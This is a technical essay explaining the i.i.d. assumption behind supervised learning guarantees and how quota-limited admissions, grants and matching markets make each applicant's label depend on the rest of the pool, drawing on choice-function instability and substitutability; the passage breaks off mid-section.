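# Why supervised learning assumes independent decisions, and what breaks when labels depend on the other units

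## What supervised learning assumes about its examples

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program fits a prediction rule to past cases with known answers, then applies it to new cases. Spam filters and credit scores work this way. Recruiters and admissions officers use such rules to rank candidates for review, and applicants use them to judge their own chances, as Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) describe in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*.

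The standard theory treats each case as an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution. Admissions to a selective programme don't fit this assumption well, because with thirty places and three hundred applicants, whether one person gets in depends partly on who else applied. How much this matters depends on what the assumption is used for.

### Examples, loss and risk

In a programme's records of its past applicants, each applicant is one unit of the data, with features x (grades, test scores) and a label y, which is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. A model f is a function that takes x and returns a guess at y. A loss function ℓ measures how bad each kind of mistake is. Zero-one loss, the usual choice in classification, is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Some tasks need a loss that treats some mistakes as worse than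 others. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, a University of Copenhagen textbook, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a missed fire costs the house and a false alarm costs the 2,000 kroner of a fire-brigade call.

Two averages of the loss matter. The risk is the expected loss on a new unit:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The empirical risk is the average loss on the n units at hand:

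R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The programme cares about the risk, but nobody can compute it because the distribution of future applicants is unknown. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), therefore picks the model with the lowest empirical risk from some class of models. Much of practical training is ERM with an added penalty on complicated models.

ERM needs no assumption about independence, since a computer can minimise an average over any table of numbers. The assumption comes in when we ask why a low R̂ should mean a low R. The usual answer starts from the framework that von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) set out in *Statistical Learning Theory*, in which the training units are independent draws from a joint distribution P over features and labels. P may have any shape, does not change over time, and is unknown to the learner. The features need not determine the label.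 If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, then no rule that predicts sex from height alone can err less than 40% of the time at that height. Anyone who knew the conditional probability η(x) = P(y = 1 | x) could write down the best possible classifier, which predicts 1 wherever η(x) is at least one half.

This kind of sampling is called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call the independence assumption "rather strong". In their examples, it fits a large collection of handwritten digits from many writers well, but it fits drug discovery badly, where testing a compound is expensive and chemists pick by hand the few they test.

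### From a sample average to a guarantee

Suppose someone fixes a model f before seeing any data, and the loss always lies between 0 and 1. The losses on n i.i.d. units are then n independent numbers with the same mean, R(f). Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that their average flatters the model by ε or more:

P( R(f) − R̂(f) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The proof uses independence in one step. Let S be the sum over all units of R(f) minus the observed loss. For any positive λ, S reaches nε exactly when exp(λS) reaches exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level, so the probability that S reaches nε is at most E[exp(λS)] / exp(λnε). The quantity exp(λS) is a product of n factors, one for each unit. Because the factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, which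 can fail when they are dependent. Each of these means is at most exp(λ²/8), so the bound becomes exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). Setting λ = 4ε gives exp(−2nε²).

Without independence, the factoring step isn't justified, and the conclusion can be false. Seldin gives an exercise to construct dependent 0–1 variables whose average is always at least one half away from its expected value. One solution is to toss a fair coin once and write the result down n times. Each entry has mean one half, but the average is always 0 or 1, however large n is. Milder dependence weakens the conclusion less, and bounds for dependent data quantify how much.

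Solving the inequality for ε gives a form that is easier to use. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For 10,000 units and 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, and the square root of 3.0/20,000 is about 0.0122. So if a model errs on 15% of 10,000 independent units, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most about 16.2%. (A two-sided bound is slightly wider, at 0.0136.) Halving the gap takes four times as many units. The formula is appealing largely because it doesn't depend on the number of features or the shape of P.

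ERM chooses its model after seeing the data, not before, so it favours models that fit the sample by chance. Seldin gives an extreme example in which a learner tries to predict from a student's number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, and the model class contains every possible rule. After a sample of n students, some rule fits perfectly, so the empirical risk is zero. At least half of the students are still unseen, and on those the rule does no better than a coin toss, so its risk is at least one quarter.

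For a finite class of M models, the repair is a union bound, which limits the chance that at least one model looks too good to the sum of the separate chances. Allowing each model a failure probability of δ/M replaces ln(1/δ) in the formula with ln(M/δ), so the gap grows slowly with M. With 10,000 units at 95% confidence, it is 0.012 for one model, 0.022 for a thousand and 0.029 for a million. In the birthday example, though, M is 2 to the power 2n, and the formula gives a gap above 0.8, which is rightly too large to be a useful guarantee.

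Most classes in use are infinite, since a weight can take any real value. The guarantee then has to come from uniform convergence, meaning that R̂ is close to R for every model in the class at the same time. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found the way in. However many models a class contains, it can label a finite set of units in only finitely many ways. Consider straight lines through the origin of a plane, each splitting the plane into a positive and a negative side. On two points these lines can produce all four labellings, but on three points at most six of the eight. The largest number of points on which a class can produce every labelling is its VC dimension, here 2. Writing m(2n) for the most labellings that the class can produce on 2n points, the gap is at most

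√( 8 · ln(2m(2n)/δ) / n )

The 2n arises because the proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. This comparison uses the i.i.d. assumption twice. The second sample's average must be close to the risk, and swapping units between the two samples must leave every probability unchanged. For lines through the origin, m(2n) is 4n, and 10,000 units give a gap of about 0.107. This is nearly nine times the gap for a single model, but it holds for whichever line ERM picks. A common refinement, Rademacher complexity, measures the richness of a class by how well its models can match random labels on the sample.

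### Three jobs for one assumption

These bounds run together three separate ideas, and each of them can fail while the others hold.

Supervised learning assumes that every unit, past and future, comes from the same distribution P. There is then a single fixed function η(x) to learn, which links features to labels, and the risk of f is a single number. In admissions, η(x) would be the chance that a person with record x gets in, as a function of the record alone. In Seldin's example of a failure, a model forecasts congestion on a network link. Once operators use the forecasts to reroute traffic, the relation that the model learned no longer holds.

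Another is that averages settle down as data accumulate. Independence does this job, and the copied coin toss shows what its absence can cost.

The assumption also lets a held-out set stand for future cases. Analysts train on one part of the data and measure the error on the rest, which works because, for a finished model, a held-out unit and a new unit are two draws from the same source. A model trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested on other *Wall Street Journal* articles may get an excellent score and still do badly on Twitter. If the analyst compares twenty models on the held-out set and keeps the best, that model's measured error is biased downwards. For dated product reviews, Seldin recommends training on the earlier ones and testing on the later ones, because a random split would hide any drift.

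Some of these assumptions can fail while others hold. If every image in a set of digit images appears ten times, the relation between image and digit is unchanged, but averages settle as slowly as they would in a set a tenth of the size. A random split also puts copies of the same image in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by memorizing. If examples are instead drawn independently from a distribution that shifts every year, averages over past units still settle normally, but they describe a relation that no longer holds.

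Supervised learning relies on i.i.d. sampling more than it seems to, because it assumes little else. Wasserman (2015) argues in *The Role of Assumptions in Machine Learning and Statistics* that pure prediction needs few assumptions, whereas estimating a model's parameters needs many. His example is the lasso, which fits a linear formula under a cap on the total size of its weights. With n i.i.d. units and d bounded features, its risk comes within a multiple of √(log d / n) of the risk of the best formula under the same cap, even if the true relation is nowhere near linear. The bound doesn't require constant variance or normal errors either, but it still assumes i.i.d. sampling.

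### Independent data and independent decisions

"Independence" in machine learning refers to two things that are easy to confuse. Independent data is a property of how the units came about. Independent decisions are a property of the model: its output for one unit depends on that unit's features and nothing else. Dong and colleagues write the usual classifier as

f(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

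where s is a learned score and t a fixed threshold, often 0.5. This is a per-unit model. Give it the same applicant among weak rivals or strong ones and the output is the same. Whatever it reflects about competition it has absorbed from the pool behind its training labels.

The i.i.d. assumption makes a rule of the form f(x) natural. If the pairs (x, y) are independent and P is known, the other units' features carry no information about this unit's label, so the probability that yᵢ = 1 given all the features in the dataset is η(xᵢ). When the total loss is a sum over units, a rule of the form f(x) can therefore do as well as one that uses every unit's features.

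Still, either kind of independence can occur without the other. A burst of photographs of one cat is heavily dependent data, but a per-unit model is adequate for it because whether one picture shows a cat does not depend on the picture next to it. Conversely, the labels can be fixed facts about individuals while the purpose concerns the group. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work on imputing race from other attributes, where deciding person by person distorts the overall distribution of imputed labels. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 people a 60% chance of belonging to some group. A threshold of 0.5 makes the best guess for each person but puts all 1,000 in the group, 400 more than the expected 600.

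Admissions are a harder case because each applicant's true label depends on the other applicants. Economists describe such a process with a choice function, which takes a whole pool of applicants and returns the accepted subset.

### Exchangeability

Exchangeability is a weaker condition often used in place of i.i.d. Units are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. All i.i.d. units are exchangeable, but exchangeable units need not be independent. The copied coin toss is exchangeable because shuffling identical entries changes nothing. Two draws without replacement from an urn with one ball marked +1 and one marked −1 are also exchangeable because both orders are equally likely, even though the first draw determines the second.

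The coin also shows that exchangeability alone does not make averages settle near a fixed value, but exchangeability does provide a version of the held-out guarantee. Conformal prediction, a method for putting a range around a forecast, requires only this assumption. To predict a new unit's label, the method tries each candidate value in turn. It adds the new unit to the data with that value as its label, refits the model on everything, and compares the new unit's error with the errors on the old units. It discards candidates that make the new error unusually large, and the rest form the prediction set. If the units are exchangeable, the new unit is no more likely than any other to have the largest error, so with 99 old units and one new one, the chance is 1 in 100 (leaving ties aside). The set therefore contains the true label with the probability the user chose in advance, and, as Wasserman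 stresses, this holds even if the fitted model is wrong.

### Where the assumption came from and why it persists

Statistical learning theory began in Russia in the 1960s, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis built its core. In 1984, Leslie Valiant gave learning a computational definition, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A PAC learner must, with high probability, return a rule with small error. This must hold for any distribution, as long as the training examples and the cases the learner faces later are independent draws from it. According to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Warmuth and Haussler combined the two approaches in 1989 by placing Vapnik and Chervonenkis's VC dimension inside Valiant's framework.

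The assumption has lasted partly because it is simple and turns a hard question about the future into a calculation about averages. It also matches what a survey statistician does when picking names at random from a register, and it spares the analyst from having to state how the units depend on each other, which is often unknown. *Lecture notes* (2026) on Gaussian processes and feature learning offer a more practical defence, that the assumption is reasonable because it amounts to working with a clean dataset. In a set of cat and dog pictures, a toad breaks "identically distributed" and a repeated picture breaks "independent", and a careful curator removes both. This defence works for pictures, but cleaning the data does not remove dependence that arises when the labels are made. Deleting duplicates from an admissions file, for example, does not change the competition for places.

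Some theory, such as individual-sequence prediction, drops the assumption altogether and does not even require the data to be random. The forecaster takes a weighted average of N given forecasting methods and shrinks the weights of those that have done badly. After n rounds, its average loss is at most √(ln N / (2n)) above that of the best method on the list. For 1,000 methods and 10,000 rounds, that is 0.019, whatever the sequence. Its error can still be high if every method on the list is poor. The forecaster must also see the right answer after each round.

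### The finite-population objection

The most basic objection is that, in social settings, there may be no random process for P to describe. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, a 2024 chapter, separates two kinds of statistics with the example of a bolt manufacturer, who can ask how many bolts in a box of 100 are defective or how many defective bolts the machine produces on average. The first question is about a finite population with a definite count, and the second is about the random process that produces the bolts. Learning theory is built on the second kind of question, so it assumes such a process exists.

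Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that no such distributions exist. They accept that a fixed distribution is a useful idealisation for dice and roulette wheels. For people, they say, the "true" probability depends on which population and which years one has in mind. Suppose only three of millions of borrowers share some very favourable profile, and two of them happened to default. Nobody would want to call two thirds the true risk of that profile, or to turn down the next such applicant because of it. They also trained income models on US census data, using either the latest year or the latest four. For well-tuned models, around a tenth of the predictions differed by at least 10% between the two versions, while accuracy hardly changed. This fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because two finite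 samples would give somewhat different models even if a true distribution existed.

Their replacement is an urn. Put all the labelled units of interest in it, those already seen and those still to come, draw a training set without replacement, and count the possible draws in which some model's training error is far from its error on the units left behind. No probability enters, only counting. For l training units, at least as many left over, and a class of VC dimension h, the share of draws in which the gap exceeds ε is less than

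9 · (2l)ʰ / h! · exp(−ε²l/4)

With 10,000 training units and the earlier lines through the origin (h = 2), the share falls to 5% at a gap of about 0.099, compared with 0.107 under the classical bound. This supports their statement that finite populations leave learning theory nearly unchanged. Hoeffding showed in 1963 that his inequality also holds for sampling without replacement. If the first draws are above average, the balls left in the urn are below average, so later draws tend to bring the running mean back down.

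It is unclear whether the urn removes the assumption or only moves it elsewhere. The theorem holds for most of the possible draws, but in practice there is only one, in which the past is drawn first and the future is what remains. Applying the theorem to that split requires believing that it is not one of the rare bad draws. Treating all draws as equally likely would be enough, but Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that this is an additional assumption, a form of exchangeability. They think exchangeability is open to much the same criticism as i.i.d. The urn does make the analysis more explicit, since the analyst must now name the population to which a prediction applies.

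As in the older theory, every ball in the urn has its label before anyone draws. But an applicant to a programme with thirty places has no label until the pool closes, and moving one strong candidate from this year's pool to next year's can change the labels of other applicants in both years.

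## How a limited number of places ties labels together

A choice function makes this dependence exact. Let X be a pool, meaning everyone who applies in one round, and let C(X) be the group that the programme accepts. The label of applicant i is then

yᵢ = 1 if xᵢ is in C(X), and 0 otherwise

In the standard theory, xᵢ alone determines the probability that yᵢ = 1. Here yᵢ can change when somebody else in X changes, even if xᵢ stays the same. Dong and colleagues add a quota rule, under which a programme with q places accepts everyone if at most q people apply, and exactly q people otherwise.

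The quota ties the labels together. A driving test has a pass mark but no quota, so one learner's result has no effect on another's. Some programmes have both a quota and a minimum standard, and leave places empty rather than take weak applicants. Their labels depend on one another only in years when more applicants meet the standard than there are places.

### One applicant in two pools

Suppose a programme has two places and ranks applicants by a test score. Ana scores 90, Ben 80 and Carla 70, so Ana and Ben get in. If Dmitri, who scores 85, applies instead of Carla, Ana and Dmitri get in and Ben doesn't, even though his score, the ranking rule and the number of places haven't changed.

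A per-unit model must be wrong about Ben in one of the two pools. Training on both pools doesn't help, because the dataset then contains the same features with opposite labels. This looks like random noise or an inconsistent committee, even though C involves no chance.

### Drift under an unchanged rule

Concept drift usually means a change over time in the relation between features and labels. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, separate real drift, a change in p(y|x), from virtual drift, a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) the same. If more strong candidates apply to take a driving test, the drift is virtual, since people with a given level of skill still pass as often. Under a quota, the same change in who applies lowers the chance of selection for everyone ranked below the newcomers, so a change in p(x) produces a change in p(y|x). As Dong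 and colleagues point out, this happens even when the choice function stays fixed. An analyst who saw the same record succeed one year and fail the next might well wrongly conclude that the committee had raised its standards.

Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, trace drift to circumstances that affect the label but are missing from the features. In their example, overloaded machines in a computer cluster should pass work to idle ones. Whether a machine is overloaded depends on the mix of jobs, but the learning program is given only the queue lengths. Their account also fits a per-unit model of admissions, where the missing circumstance is the rest of the pool.

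Their remedy is to train on a window of recent examples and drop old ones when accuracy falls. It relies on the correct answer arriving right after each prediction. An admissions office gets a year's labels all at once, after the decisions, so a model that adapts this way is always fitted to an earlier pool of applicants. Drift detectors have the same problem because, as Iovine and colleagues explain, these detectors infer drift from a rise in the model's error rate.

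Whether this counts as drift depends on what one treats as the input. If the input is the whole pool, C is a fixed function and nothing drifts. A per-unit model can also have a stable target. If each year's pool is a fresh draw of the same size from the same population, then η(x) is the share of such pools in which an applicant with record x gets in, and the differences between years act as noise. This noise does a very different amount of damage from a change in the target, which happens only when the size of the pool, its strength or the number of places changes.

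### One number for the whole pool

Suppose the programme ranks applicants by a single score and takes the top q. An applicant gets in if fewer than q others score higher, which means beating the q-th highest score among the others. The rest of the pool, however large, affects the applicant's outcome only through that score. The cutoff is the score of the lowest-scoring person accepted, and in a large pool it almost equals the q-th highest score among the others.

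If 1,000 applicants compete for 100 places and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cutoff should be near 0.90, since about 100 people score above that. Assuming even spacing loses no generality, because replacing any continuous score with its percentile in the population doesn't change the ranking.

The number of applicants who score above 0.90 varies from pool to pool. It follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. If 109 or 110 applicants score above 0.90, the programme has to raise the cutoff to exclude the extra 9 or 10. Neighbouring scores are about 0.001 apart, so the cutoff rises by about 0.0095. In general, when places make up a share p of n applicants, the standard deviation of the cutoff is about √(p(1−p)/n).

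In *Supply and Demand in Matching Markets*, Azevedo and Leshno prove a more general version for students competing for several colleges. The cutoffs are approximately normally distributed, and their spread shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of students. In simulations with 10,000 random markets of each size, the means and variances were close to the predictions with as few as 10 students per college, though the distribution was still slightly skewed with 50.

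About 4% of the 1,000 applicants score within two standard deviations of 0.90, that is, between 0.881 and 0.919. For nearly everyone else, a redraw of the pool changes nothing. A model with a fixed threshold of 0.90 gets about 8 labels wrong in an average year, because that is how far the number of people above 0.90 typically falls from 100. Smaller pools fare worse:

| Applicants | Places | Standard deviation of the cutoff | Applicants within two standard deviations | Labels a fixed threshold of 0.90 gets wrong, on average |
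|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.030 | 12% | 2.4 (2.4%) |
| 300 | 30 | 0.017 | 7% | 4.1 (1.4%) |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0095 | 4% | 7.6 (0.8%) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.0030 | 1.2% | 24 (0.2%) |

An error rate of 0.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that rejects everyone has an error rate of only 10%. The 8 mistakes equal 8% of the 100 places.

The mistakes also occur together, because borderline applicants mostly succeed or fail as a group. In the pool of 1,000, an applicant who scores 0.900 has roughly an even chance of getting in, and so does one who scores 0.901. If their labels were independent, they would get different results about half the time. They actually differ only when the cutoff lands between them, which happens in about 4% of pools. Across the whole pool, the dependence is slightly negative, because each acceptance uses up a place. Learning that one applicant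 got in lowers the chance of another, picked at random, from 100 in 1,000 to 99 in 999.

Now suppose the pool shrinks to 667 people with the same spread of scores, while the programme keeps its 100 places. The places now cover 15% of applicants, so the cutoff falls from 0.90 to about 0.85, a drop of more than five times the standard deviation that chance alone produced. The 5% of applicants who score between 0.85 and 0.90 get a different label than they would have under last year's cutoff. At a score of 0.87, the chance of acceptance rises from well under 1% to about 93%. The old cutoff would accept about 67 people and leave 33 places empty.

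A per-unit model is nearly right when the pool is large, when its size and strength stay steady relative to the number of places, and when the programme uses one ranking. A large pool reduces only chance variation, so the cutoff still moves if the ratio of places to applicants changes. For example, if the pool shrank from a million to 667,000 and the number of places stayed the same, the cutoff would fall from 0.90 to 0.85.

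A top-q model removes this error by recomputing the cutoff for each pool, which requires data on the whole pool. An admissions office has that data on the day it decides, but an applicant considering in the autumn whether to apply has to guess what the pool will be.

The applicant pool may not stay steady, because applicants respond to the cutoff. Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, model a college that keeps the same scoring formula every year and admits a fixed share of applicants. Students know last year's cutoff, and some take extra classes or test preparation to clear it. Their effort raises scores and moves this year's cutoff, and next year's students respond to the new one. The cutoff can swing from year to year, but Sahoo and Wager prove that, under conditions on how strongly students react, it settles when the number of applicants is large. They use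 the model to illustrate the growing competition for places at leading American colleges, where admitted students' maths scores on the SAT, a national entrance test, rose steadily between 1986 and 2003. A per-unit model fitted to the early years would have overestimated applicants' chances of admission in the later ones.

### Several programmes at once

Because most applicants apply to more than one programme, the programmes' cutoffs depend on each other. In *A Supply and Demand Framework for Two-Sided Matching Markets*, Azevedo and Leshno (2011) treat cutoffs much like prices. Each college has a cutoff, and each student goes to her favourite among the colleges whose cutoffs she meets. The cutoffs clear the market if no college attracts more students than it has places and every college with places left over has a cutoff of zero.

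They prove that such cutoffs correspond one to one with stable matchings in a model with a continuous mass of students. A matching is stable if no student and college would both rather have each other than what they got. With a finite number of students, several sets of cutoffs can produce the same matching, but the range of these cutoffs narrows as the market grows.

Their example has two colleges. Half of the students prefer college 1 and half prefer college 2, and each student has two independent scores, one for each college, spread evenly between 0 and 1. College 1 has places for a quarter of all students and college 2 for half. Let P₁ and P₂ be the cutoffs. Of the students who prefer college 1, a share 1 − P₁ clear its cutoff. Of those who prefer college 2, a share P₂ fail there, and a share 1 − P₁ of these clear the cutoff at college 1. Setting demand equal to places at each college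 gives

(1 + P₂)(1 − P₁)/2 = 1/4

(1 + P₁)(1 − P₂)/2 = 1/2

The only solution with cutoffs between 0 and 1 is P₁ ≈ 0.640 and P₂ ≈ 0.390.

These equations also show that a change in one college's capacity can move another college's cutoff. If college 2 expands until it has places for 60% of students, the right-hand side of the second equation becomes 0.6, and the solution moves to P₁ = 0.60 and P₂ = 0.25. College 1 has the same number of places, scoring rule and student population as before, but its cutoff has fallen by 0.04 because fewer students fall back on it after failing to get into college 2. Someone who modelled college 1 from its own records would not find the cause of this drop.

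Later work on matching, such as *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025), starts from the same equations. The idea also extends beyond colleges. In *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, Munro (2025) defines a cutoff mechanism as one where each participant's result depends only on their own submission and a short list of cutoffs. Uniform-price auctions, in which all winners pay the same price, have this form. So does deferred acceptance, which many school systems use to assign students. Students apply down their lists, and schools provisionally hold the best applicants so far and reject the rest.

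Munro applied the idea to Chile, where deferred acceptance assigns most children to schools, to estimate whether giving families information about school quality helps low-income children get into good schools. When each family's result was treated as independent of the others', the estimated gain was nearly 1.5 percentage points. When Munro allowed the cutoffs to change, it fell to 0.5. Good schools are often full, so informed families gain places partly at the expense of uninformed ones, and that advantage shrinks once everyone has the information. Families themselves reported whether they had received the information, so both estimates depend on the assumption that informed and uninformed families with the same recorded characteristics were otherwise comparable. The gap between the estimates comes from how the cutoffs were treated, though, since both use the same data.

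### Other ways for labels to depend on each other

Grants work like admissions, with a budget instead of a fixed number of seats. According to the European Commission's *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers* (2026), 1,610 of 17,066 applicants (9.4%) won Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships for young researchers in the 2025 call. NKS MSC's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowship Call 2025* reports that applications had risen by 64.6%, from 10,360 the year before. If there had been only 10,360 applicants again, 1,610 fellowships would have covered the top 15.5%. Assuming a single ranking and the same mix of quality, a proposal better than 88% of its rivals would have won in the smaller pool and lost in the larger one.

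The same call gave the proposals a second label, the Seal of Excellence. According to the European Commission's *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9,847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers* (2026), the Seal went to applicants whose proposals were excellent but could not be funded for lack of money, about six applicants for every funded fellow. Predicting which proposals reviewers will call excellent is therefore a different task from predicting which will get funding.

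The number of places can change as well as the pool. The National Cancer Institute's *Number of RPG Awards* lists 1,224 competing research grants in 2024 and 964 in 2025, although the money for them rose slightly, from about $641 million to $652 million. One reason for the drop is a new policy of paying for some grants in full at the start. The institute warns that this makes the two years hard to compare, and the same caution applies to training a model on one year and testing it on the other.

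The institute's figures also give reason to doubt that it uses a single ranking. In 2024 it had a payline, a published percentile up to which it funded applications, but 336 of the 1,224 grants were exceptions to it. It set no official payline for its main type of grant in 2025. In *An Update on Grantmaking at NCI*, Letai, the institute's director, writes that it is moving from a fixed cutoff to a more flexible model, partly to give priority to early-career researchers. Hiring for a fixed number of posts and choosing papers for a conference with limited slots have the same structure, and the selectors may also want a mix of candidates or papers.

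An auction for one item has a quota of one, and each bidder's cutoff is the highest rival bid. Munro's model of auctions includes this dependence directly, since the price in a bidder's gain depends on everyone's bids. A race for one prize has the same structure. In a large pool with many places, a fixed threshold works well because its errors are a small share of the winners, but with one place it stays unreliable however large the pool is. If 1,000 scores are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the natural threshold is 0.999, which one competitor exceeds on average. But exactly one competitor exceeds it in only 37% of pools, while nobody does in another 37% and two or more do in the remaining 26%.

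Limited attention also ties labels together, but less strictly than a limited number of places. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, count recommended content among the limited resources that learning systems allocate, alongside loans and jobs. Suppose a reader clicks on at most one article in a list. In the multinomial logit, a standard model of choice, each article has a weight, and its chance of a click is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, including one for clicking on nothing. If an article has weight 1 and "nothing" has weight 2, the article's chance of a click is one in four next to another article of weight 1, and one in eight next to an article of weight 5. A stronger neighbour lowers the chance gradually, with no cutoff, and the reader may not click at all.

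In all of these cases, a newcomer can only hurt the others, but when a programme is assembling a team, a newcomer can also help some of them. Dong and colleagues describe a music department that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists and fills its remaining places with the best of the other players. Too few cellists apply, so it turns some violinists away and takes bassists. If one more cellist auditions, the department accepts her along with a violinist it would otherwise have rejected, and two bassists lose their places. The new cellist has changed three other people's labels, and the violinist has gained from a larger pool, which can't happen under a single ranking.

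Peer influence can tie families' choices together even when every school has room for everyone who applies. In the Chilean case, a family that learns which schools are good might tell its neighbours, who then list different schools before any school makes a decision. Munro's method rules this out by assumption, on the grounds that such effects are probably very small when the information arrives shortly before the match.

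## Decision rules that no applicant-by-applicant model can represent

One new cellist at the music department's auditions changed the results of three other people, whereas under a single ranking a newcomer can change at most one other person's result. Dong and colleagues build a theory on this difference, in which a model represents a choice function if its output matches the programme's decision for every applicant in every possible pool. Whether a model can do this depends on how many existing decisions one newcomer can change and how many different people a newcomer might push out.

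### Counting the decisions that change

Take a pool X₁ and enlarge it to X₂. The choice distance between them is the number of people in X₁ whose result changes:

r(X₁, X₂) = |(X₁ ∩ C(X₂)) \ C(X₁)| + |C(X₁) \ C(X₂)|

The vertical bars count members and the backslash means "except", so the formula adds the number of people who were out and are now in to the number who were in and are now out. When Dmitri (85) joins Ana (90), Ben (80) and Carla (70) in competing for two places, Ben loses his place and nobody else's result changes, so the distance is 1. Dmitri's acceptance does not count because he had no earlier result to change.

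A choice function is d-unstable if adding one applicant to any pool changes at most d existing decisions. Its instability is the smallest d for which this holds. If k applicants join, at most d × k existing decisions change. The number can be smaller, because a later newcomer may take the place of an earlier one.

A driving test has instability 0. Any rule with instability 0 makes the same decision about an applicant in every pool. If two pools both contain Ana, expanding either one into their union doesn't change the decision about her, so she gets the same decision in both.

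A quota rule with q places can't have instability 0. Take a pool A of q applicants and a different pool B of q applicants. The programme accepts everyone in either pool when only that pool applies. Let the members of B join A one at a time. If the rule had instability 0, none of these arrivals would change a decision about anyone in A, so all of A would still be accepted at the end. The same argument, starting from B and adding A, shows that all of B would be accepted too. If the pools don't overlap, the merged pool would then have 2q successful applicants for q places, which is impossible. The proof also works if they overlap, because two different groups of q people always contain more than q people between them.

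### Removing rivals

The lowest instability a quota rule can have is therefore 1. Dong and colleagues show that the rules that reach it are exactly the substitutable ones. A choice function is substitutable if an applicant who gets in from a large pool would also get in from any smaller pool that contains them:

if X₁ ⊆ X₂, then X₁ ∩ C(X₂) ⊆ C(X₁)

In other words, removing rivals never hurts an accepted applicant. The idea is much older than its use in machine learning. *Lexicographic Choice Under Variable Capacity Constraints* (Doğan, Doğan and Yıldız, 2019) traces it to Herman Chernoff's 1954 work on decisions and notes that Kelso and Crawford brought it into matching theory in 1982 as "gross substitutes".

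To see why the two properties coincide under a quota, suppose that a rule is substitutable and that one newcomer joins a pool that already fills all q places. Everyone who gets in from the larger pool, apart from the newcomer, must also have got in from the smaller one. Both accepted groups have q members. So if the newcomer fails, the groups are identical, and if the newcomer succeeds, exactly one person has lost a place. At most one existing decision changes. (With fewer than q applicants, everyone gets in before and after.)

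Conversely, if the rule is not substitutable, some applicant is rejected from a small pool but accepted when more people join it. If we add those people one by one, at some point a single arrival must turn this applicant's rejection into an acceptance. The number of places hasn't changed, so someone who had been accepted must now be rejected. At least two decisions therefore change, so the instability is more than 1.

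Substitutability also affects whether a programme can safely divide its files among readers. *Choice and Market Design* (Alva and Doğan, 2021) shows that a substitutable quota rule is path independent, meaning that choosing in stages gives the same result as choosing all at once. An office with 30 places and 300 files can give 150 files to each of two readers, let each pick 30 by the programme's rule, and apply the rule again to the 60 that remain. The music department can't safely do this, because a reader whose pile holds violinists but no cellists may turn away a violinist the department would have wanted after seeing the cellists in the other pile.

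Substitutability also makes rejections final in deferred acceptance. A school that has rejected a student never wants her back when more students apply. According to *Stable Matching with Choice Correspondences* (2026), Hatfield and Milgrom proved in 2005 that substitutability guarantees a stable matching. Dong and colleagues call it a necessary condition, but a particular market can have a stable matching without it. For example, if there is only one orchestra and everybody wants to join it, the group it picks from the full pool is stable as long as removing the people it rejected wouldn't change its choice, even if its rule is not substitutable.

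### From one change to 2q

In the orchestra example, suppose the department has six places. Four violinists, two cellists and several strong bassists audition. The department forms two pairs of a violinist and a cellist and gives the last two places to bassists. If a third cellist also auditions, the department forms three pairs, which fill all six places, so one more violinist gets a place and the two bassists lose theirs.

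If a newcomer's arrival makes n people lose their places in a full programme, n others must take those places. The number of existing decisions that change is 2n − 1 if the newcomer takes one of the places, and 2n otherwise. In the orchestra example, n = 2 and the newcomer gets in, so 3 existing decisions change. Dong and colleagues also describe a department that builds string trios, where one player can complete a trio and push out three bassists (5 changes), and another that builds quartets (7 changes).

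Since n can't exceed q, instability can't exceed 2q. A contrived rule with two places reaches this limit. Suppose a programme ranks Lena, Marek, Nora, Omar and Pia in that order and normally admits the top two applicants. But Nora and Omar are a famous duo, and the programme admits them whenever both apply, unless Pia applies too. If Lena, Marek and Nora apply, it admits Lena and Marek. If Omar joins, it admits Nora and Omar, which changes all three existing decisions. If Pia then joins, the programme rejects her and goes back to Lena and Marek. This changes the decisions for all four other applicants, which equals the limit of 2q.

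The last part of Dong and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that larger teams give every value from 1 to 2q. (For an odd d, their proof rounds d/2 down when computing the team size, where it should round up. The theorem still holds.) An even number of changes requires a newcomer who, like Pia, alters the outcome without getting in. Their real-world example is the American presidential election of 1912. If William Taft would have beaten Woodrow Wilson in a two-way race, then Theodore Roosevelt's candidacy changed the result for both men although Roosevelt lost. The same thing happens if a university would admit a student with a rare interest, but would reject both students if a second applicant shared it.

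### Who loses the place

Instability 1 fixes how many people a newcomer can push out. Variability is about which people they could be. For a quota rule with instability 1, take a pool, list everyone in the accepted group whom some possible newcomer would push out, and count the names. The variability is the largest such count over all pools:

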